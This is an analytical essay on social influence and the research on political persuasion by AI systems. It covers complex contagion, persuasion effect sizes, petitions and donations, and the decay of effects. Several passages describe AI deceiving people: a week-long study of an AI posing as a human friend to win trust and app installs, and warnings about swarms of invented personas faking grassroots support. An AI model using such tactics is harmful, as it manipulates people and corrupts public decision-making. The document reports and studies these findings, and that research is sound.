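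The sociologist Doug McAdam found the application forms of the Freedom Summer volunteers, and in 1986 he compared 720 applicants who took part with 239 who withdrew. Both groups strongly supported the cause. Those who took part belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other volunteers. This doesn't prove that their friends kept them from withdrawing, because committed activists tend to have activist friends and some friends had probably decided to go together. But everyone he compared had applied, so the difference wasn't simply one between supporters and bystanders.

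Friends might matter because people want to see others take a risk before taking it themselves. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy modelled this in 2007 as complex contagion, in which a person adopts a behaviour only after several of their contacts have. News is a simple contagion, since one contact is enough to pass it on.

Suppose a household will join a rent strike only if at least two households it knows have joined. On one long street, every household knows the two nearest on each side. If numbers 1 and 2 strike, number 3 knows both and joins. Number 4 knows 2 and 3, so it joins too, and the strike spreads to the end of the street.

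Now suppose that each household still knows four others, but they are scattered at random across a town of 10,000 households, 100 of which are on strike. The chances of knowing at least one or at least two strikers are

at least one = 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

at least two = 1 − 0.99⁴ − (4 × 0.01 × 0.99³) = 0.06%

Through scattered ties, about 390 of the other 9,900 households know a striker and can hear about the strike. Only about six know two strikers and join, which is too few to keep the strike growing.

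Granovetter expected people with many weak ties to be best placed to start a risky activity, because such an activity needs many early participants before it takes off. Centola and Macy's model suggests that he was right about needing many early participants, but that those participants have to know the same people.

A leader with a tie to every household could change the result. If tenants counted Maria as one of their two contacts, each would need only one more, and the strike would spread as easily as news. But Maria owns her house and can't be evicted for withholding rent, so her encouragement is poor evidence that striking is safe. Encouragement from an AI system would be poor evidence for the same reason, and adding more instances wouldn't help because none of them could be evicted either.

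Lack of trust is another obstacle. Granovetter suggested that people trust a leader when someone they know can vouch for that leader and intercede with the leader on their behalf if necessary. He used this to explain how Boston's West End, a close-knit Italian neighbourhood, could fail to organize against the redevelopment that destroyed it. If its residents belonged to tight circles with few ties to one another, hardly anyone could vouch for a leader from another circle. He offered this as a possibility and had no data on who knew whom in the neighbourhood.

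### How many shallow ties replace a close one

Suppose Maria has 150 close ties, more than most people could keep up, and each of these people will act for her with a probability of 0.3. Assume that nobody would act without being asked:

expected supporters = 150 × 0.3 = 45

If a shallow contact adds only 0.005 to the probability that someone acts, matching this takes

45 / 0.005 = 9,000 contacts

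The result depends entirely on the added probability:

| Added probability per shallow contact | Contacts needed to match 45 supporters |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 900 |
| 0.005 | 9,000 |
| 0.0039 (turnout, Facebook message with friends' faces) | About 11,500 |
| 0.0013 (vote choice, average of earlier campaign experiments) | About 34,600 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

For campaign contact, the interval that Kalla and Broockman report means that as few as about 8,200 contacts could be enough, or that no number would be. An AI system could easily make that many contacts, but even a million would achieve nothing if each one had no effect, and they would harm its cause if they annoyed people.

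Who is contacted can also matter more than how many people are contacted. Working America, whose canvassers took part in Kalla and Broockman's nine experiments, ran trials early in the campaign to find out which voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* that in one state, choosing voters based on these trials gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing them by polling, experience and intuition. At the average effect of 0.13 percentage points, gaining 5.6 votes would take about 4,300 conversations. The method doesn't work in every election, and only a large campaign can afford it.

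A small number of people can also decide an outcome. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If Maria needs a permit from a council of nine, the support of five councillors helps her more than the support of thousands of residents.

### From news to loyalty

Brief contact is much better at some kinds of influence than others. We can compare them roughly by applying the experiments' results to 10,000 people. For passing on information, the table uses *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), an experiment with a simulated version of Facebook. Among 267 participants who saw reminders to vote, the number who had heard of an upcoming election rose from 55 to 131. In a group of the same size that saw no reminders, it rose from 44 to 50.

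| Kind of influence | Brief contact | Result per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | Election reminders on a simulated Facebook | About 2,600 more had heard of the election |
| Prompting a cheap act | Facebook's 2010 message without friends' faces | About 1,800 clicked "I Voted" |
| Getting people to vote | The same message without friends' faces | 0 more voted (−55 to 55) |
| Getting people to vote | The same message with friends' faces | 39 more voted (6 to 72) |
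| Changing votes | Campaign contact close to a general election | 13 more votes (−29 to 55) |
| Winning loyalty under risk | None tested | Unknown; close ties went with taking part in Freedom Summer |

The people and settings differ, so the steep fall from the first two rows to the rest matters more than the exact numbers. Some of those who clicked the button would have told their friends that they had voted even if there had been no button.

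A campaign needs several of these kinds of influence at once. Maria wants thousands of people to hear about Saturday's meeting, but she also needs a few dozen who will still come if the police threaten to break it up. Shallow ties can spread the news with little effort. Groups of friends who already trust each other are better prospects for the few dozen, and winning over two people in the same group may help more than winning over 20 who have never met.

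## Experiments on influence by AI systems

Researchers have had AI systems argue about politics with tens of thousands of people. A conversation of about ten minutes typically moves the average opinion by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Nearly all of these experiments stop after one conversation, so they test how persuasive an AI is as a stranger. A few ask people to give money, sign their names or stay in touch for a week.

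### Changing opinions in one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. In the last of the study's three experiments, the four models moved opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points relative to a control group. An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed their minds completely.

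Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Models told to supply information had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could check was associated with another 0.3 points. Some of the claims were false, and the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Kalla and Broockman found the opposite in door-to-door canvassing, where stories worked and arguments had no detectable effect. Models that followed instructions to imitate this kind of canvassing did worse than models with no particular strategy. The difference in goals may explain some of this, since the canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice and the models were arguing about policy.

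AI systems have quickly become more persuasive relative to people. In OpenAI's tests for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), voice conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reported that seven newer models did better than advertisements. But advertisements can't answer questions, so they are easier to beat than a skilled person.

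Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner who tried to change their minds, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

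| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came from its speed. The models wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

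Speed lets an AI system talk to more people and also put about 37 checkable claims into each conversation, compared with 12 at human speed. It isn't clear that anyone would tolerate so many claims from an AI they talk to every evening.

### What knowing the person adds

If relationships make AI more persuasive, knowing something about a person should help to change that person's mind. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. They gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it. They trained models on conversations that came with such details and with facts such as age, gender and party. They also used the same information to choose the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is small beside several other changes:

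| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to supply information | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a second model that predicts their effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Using GPT-4o's version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

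An earlier experiment had suggested that personal information matters much more. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic demographic facts about its opponent. People whose AI opponent had these facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its position than people who debated a human. If half of those who debated a human moved that way, which is odds of 1 to 1, the share for the AI would be

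1.817 / (1 + 1.817) = 64.5%

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2025.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues compared a personalized AI with a human, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared one with the same kind of AI without personal information. Without the demographic facts, GPT-4 still did better than humans, though by an amount that chance could explain (p = 0.31). Its advantage was clear with the facts and unclear without them, but that doesn't show that the facts made the difference. With only about 200 people in each of four groups, Salvi and colleagues could easily have overestimated or underestimated the benefit.

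Personalization may also add less when a model is already persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which personal targeting added little to strong generic prompts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results conflict because researchers use personal information in different ways, and cites a recommendation to use personality or moral values instead of demographics. But richer information can't easily explain the difference between these two studies, because the one that used only demographic facts reported the larger benefit.

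People also reveal a lot during a conversation. If Tom types that he opposes a new road because of the noise, a model can respond to that without any stored facts about him. Such facts would add most when they cover something he hasn't mentioned.

None of these experiments tests how a shared history affects influence. A list of Tom's opinions is very different from months of conversations about his divorce, and he might listen more to a system that had helped him through it. But an operator that only wants to win an argument with a new user probably gains little by collecting personal details first.

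### Getting people to sign and give

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI could lead people to act, using a sample of 14,779 British adults. After a conversation of about seven minutes on one of eight causes, participants could visit another website and sign a real petition with their name and email address, which takes more effort than changing an answer in a survey. Conversations with an AI that argued for the cause raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

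Facts changed opinions in these experiments too, but they were no better than other approaches at getting people to sign. In the second experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, the least of eight strategies. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a combination of strategies raised it by 23.7. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. But one experiment had only 15 versions and the other had eight, and their effects on signing were often similar, so a moderate link between changing opinions and winning signatures could have gone unnoticed.

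The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but won signatures mainly from existing supporters. This finding is exploratory but plausible. Someone building a coalition might therefore use AI most effectively to find people who already agree and get them to act.

In the last part of their comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested fundraising. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus they had earned in the study. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This made the AI more than three times as effective, whereas the first version of the preprint, in June 2026, gave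 a figure of nearly three times.

The gap between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is more certain than the ratio. The gap was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' own effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, and might do better in person. They were strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not have the same advantage over someone people know and trust.

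The AI's conversation also raised very little money. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their attention cost £2, more than nine times what the conversation raised. A charity would lose money this way unless people gave their attention for free.

It isn't clear that liking or trusting an AI makes people more generous. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments on charitable giving that varied an AI's emotional language and apparent personality. The variations affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

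### A week of contact

Very few experiments have had an AI keep in contact with people for a week and then ask them for something. The month-long trials by Fang and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues looked mainly at attachment and wellbeing. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, in which criminals befriend people online to take their money. Gressel and colleagues believe theirs was the first week-long study of an AI posing as a human friend.

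Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought both partners were people, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The volunteers reported more trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. About ten volunteers (46%) installed the AI's app, and about four (18%) installed the human's.

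These numbers are too small to be sure the difference is real. Depending on how many people installed both apps, a gap of six would arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time. The partners also recommended different apps, and ten other volunteers left before the end. The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and did this as part of their job, so an enthusiastic new friend might have been more persuasive.

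The volunteers believed they were talking to a person, which matters even more for the argument about relationships. The experiment suggests that an AI can gain trust by deception, but it provides little evidence of how people would respond to the same request from a companion they knew was an AI. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly picked it out.

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam organizations. Junior workers, who make up 87% of the staff, handle the weeks of conversation that build trust, and AI already does some of this work. Senior staff take over to ask for large sums, a step that interviewees said was too important to automate. Practice may have changed since the interviews.

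### Letters to legislators

An AI system could also try to influence the few people who make a decision. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent tens of thousands of letters to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, wrote the rest. As they reported in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), legislators answered GPT-3's letters almost as often as the students' letters.

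The experiment showed that a model from 2020 could already pass for a constituent. It didn't show that the letters changed any votes, since answering letters is a routine part of a legislator's job. Later experiments on AI persuasion have mostly studied the public. No experiment seems to have had an AI stay in touch with officials over time and measured what the officials decided.

### Invented crowds

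Operators could also make a cause look more popular than it is. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI agents that work together and imitate how people behave in a community. The colleagues include Nick Bostrom, as well as David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who also worked on the 2025 persuasion experiments.

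Such personas could exploit people's tendency to wait for others before taking a risk. In the rent-strike example, two invented tenants on a neighbourhood forum might seem like much better evidence that striking was safe than encouragement from an AI would. The deception would be harder to maintain where people can knock on each other's doors. A strike that depended on invented tenants could also collapse once the real ones found out.

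The article is a warning and doesn't report an experiment. Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the eventual effect of AI swarms isn't predetermined.

### Whether people would pay attention

Sceptics reply that these experiments skip the hardest part of persuasion, getting people to listen. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers focus too much on how a message affects each person and too little on how many people it reaches. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news however widely they use AI.

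Chen and colleagues advertised conversations with a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. One advertisement offered $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 10,000 people would start about 88 conversations. If each conversation made a person five percentage points more likely to support the policy, as their experiments found after about a month, around four people would change their position.

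They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and video advertising $100. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well on the public as on paid participants, while cutting the effect of video advertising by 99%. That was the most pessimistic forecast from the 12 experts they consulted. The median expert expected video advertising to keep 14% of its effect. An advertisement that costs $0.05 per viewing and has an effect of 5 percentage points in an experiment would then cost

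$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) = about $7

per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues' own conclusion was that chatbots didn't yet offer much more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, mainly because so few people could be induced to talk to them.

The result applies best to an AI that has to find an audience. An assistant with a billion weekly users already has one, although they come for recipes and help with work. A relationship with users might therefore matter mainly because it keeps them coming back, even if it didn't make the assistant's arguments more convincing. Nobody seems to have tested how many users would stay if their assistant began to campaign.

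### Whether the effects last

The objection that AI's effects fade has had the most testing, and it is largely right. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Researchers have since waited longer:

| What the conversation changed | Immediate effect | Later effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants (chatbot) | About 13 points | About 5 points | Five weeks |
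| Political opinions (AI) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
| Political opinions (human persuaders) | 7.3 points | None detected | 5 to 10 months |
| Donations to Save the Children (AI) | 21.3 pence | None detected | About 4.5 months |

The last three rows come from a survey that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in September 2026. The AI's effect on opinion lasted better than the human effect, but only 14% of it remained. To retest the effect on donations, they gave people a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI months earlier were no longer detectably more generous.

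An AI that stays in touch could renew its influence before it disappears. Suppose that a conversation each month moves Tom's opinion by 10 points and that 40% of any shift survives until the next one. After many months, the shift just after a conversation approaches

10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

and just before the next one it is still 6.7 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Tom might have heard all the arguments by then, and Kirk and colleagues found that people enjoyed talking to the same AI less as the month went on.

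*Talk2AI* (2026) provides data that could help settle this. It contains more than 30,000 messages from four rounds of conversations between AI systems and 770 Italian adults, with measures of persuasion for each session.

### When everyone has the same tools

Another reply is that rival systems would cancel each other out. The main persuasion experiments can't test this, because they compare people who heard an AI argue for one side with people who heard no argument on the issue. If two campaigns used systems that moved opinion by 11.8 and 8.6 points in opposite directions, and one effect subtracted from the other, opinion would still move about 3 points toward the side with the more persuasive system. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for, so equal access wouldn't guarantee equal influence. Relationships could also limit this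 cancelling, since someone who confides in only one assistant may never hear from its rival.

Mass personal contact might also lose its value once everyone can send it. Suppose that a legislator receives 200 letters about a school closure, and 160 come from parents who would change their vote over it. An AI then sends another 1,800 for people who barely care. The share of letters with a vote at stake falls from 80% to

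160 / 2,000 = 8%

The legislator might stop reading letters and give more weight to who attends public meetings. The effort of writing used to show that a constituent cared, much as grooming shows that an animal is willing to spend time on a partner. If this is right, the AI's letters would eventually be useless to its operator too.

No experiment has tested this directly. Kreps and Kriner sent their letters before most people had access to a capable language model, so repeating their experiment would show whether legislators now answer letters less often, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

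Related experiments suggest that people don't reject an argument just because it comes from an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the result stated in its title. Chen and colleagues had some chatbots say they were human and others say they were AI, and found no difference in how much the two groups changed people's opinions. These experiments can't show whether personal attention from an AI would keep its value, because a letter or a friendly message gets part of its value from the effort behind it, while the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

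*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines how people react to the contact itself. Participants in the United States and Britain imagined that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. Their answers can show how people feel about the idea of such contact, but not how they would react to receiving several such messages in a day.

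### From an opinion to an ally

An ally has to be willing to act weeks or months after a conversation, when the request may be inconvenient or risky. The experiments measured easier actions. Petition signers gave their names and email addresses a few minutes after talking to the AI, donors gave part of a bonus they had just received, and Gressel and colleagues' volunteers installed a free app. If a petition signature did count as support, the AI would need only about 230 conversations to match Maria's 45 supporters in the last section's break-even calculation.

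The study found no lasting effect on donations, so a single act should not be treated as loyalty. People may have given because the AI had just made a good case, without feeling that they owed it or the charity anything more.

To test whether an AI can win allies, researchers could randomly assign people to talk to it regularly for three months or not at all. The AI would then ask both groups to give up a Saturday for the same cause, and the researchers would count how many people from each group came. The AI would have to ask again a month later, because some people in the first group might come once out of politeness.
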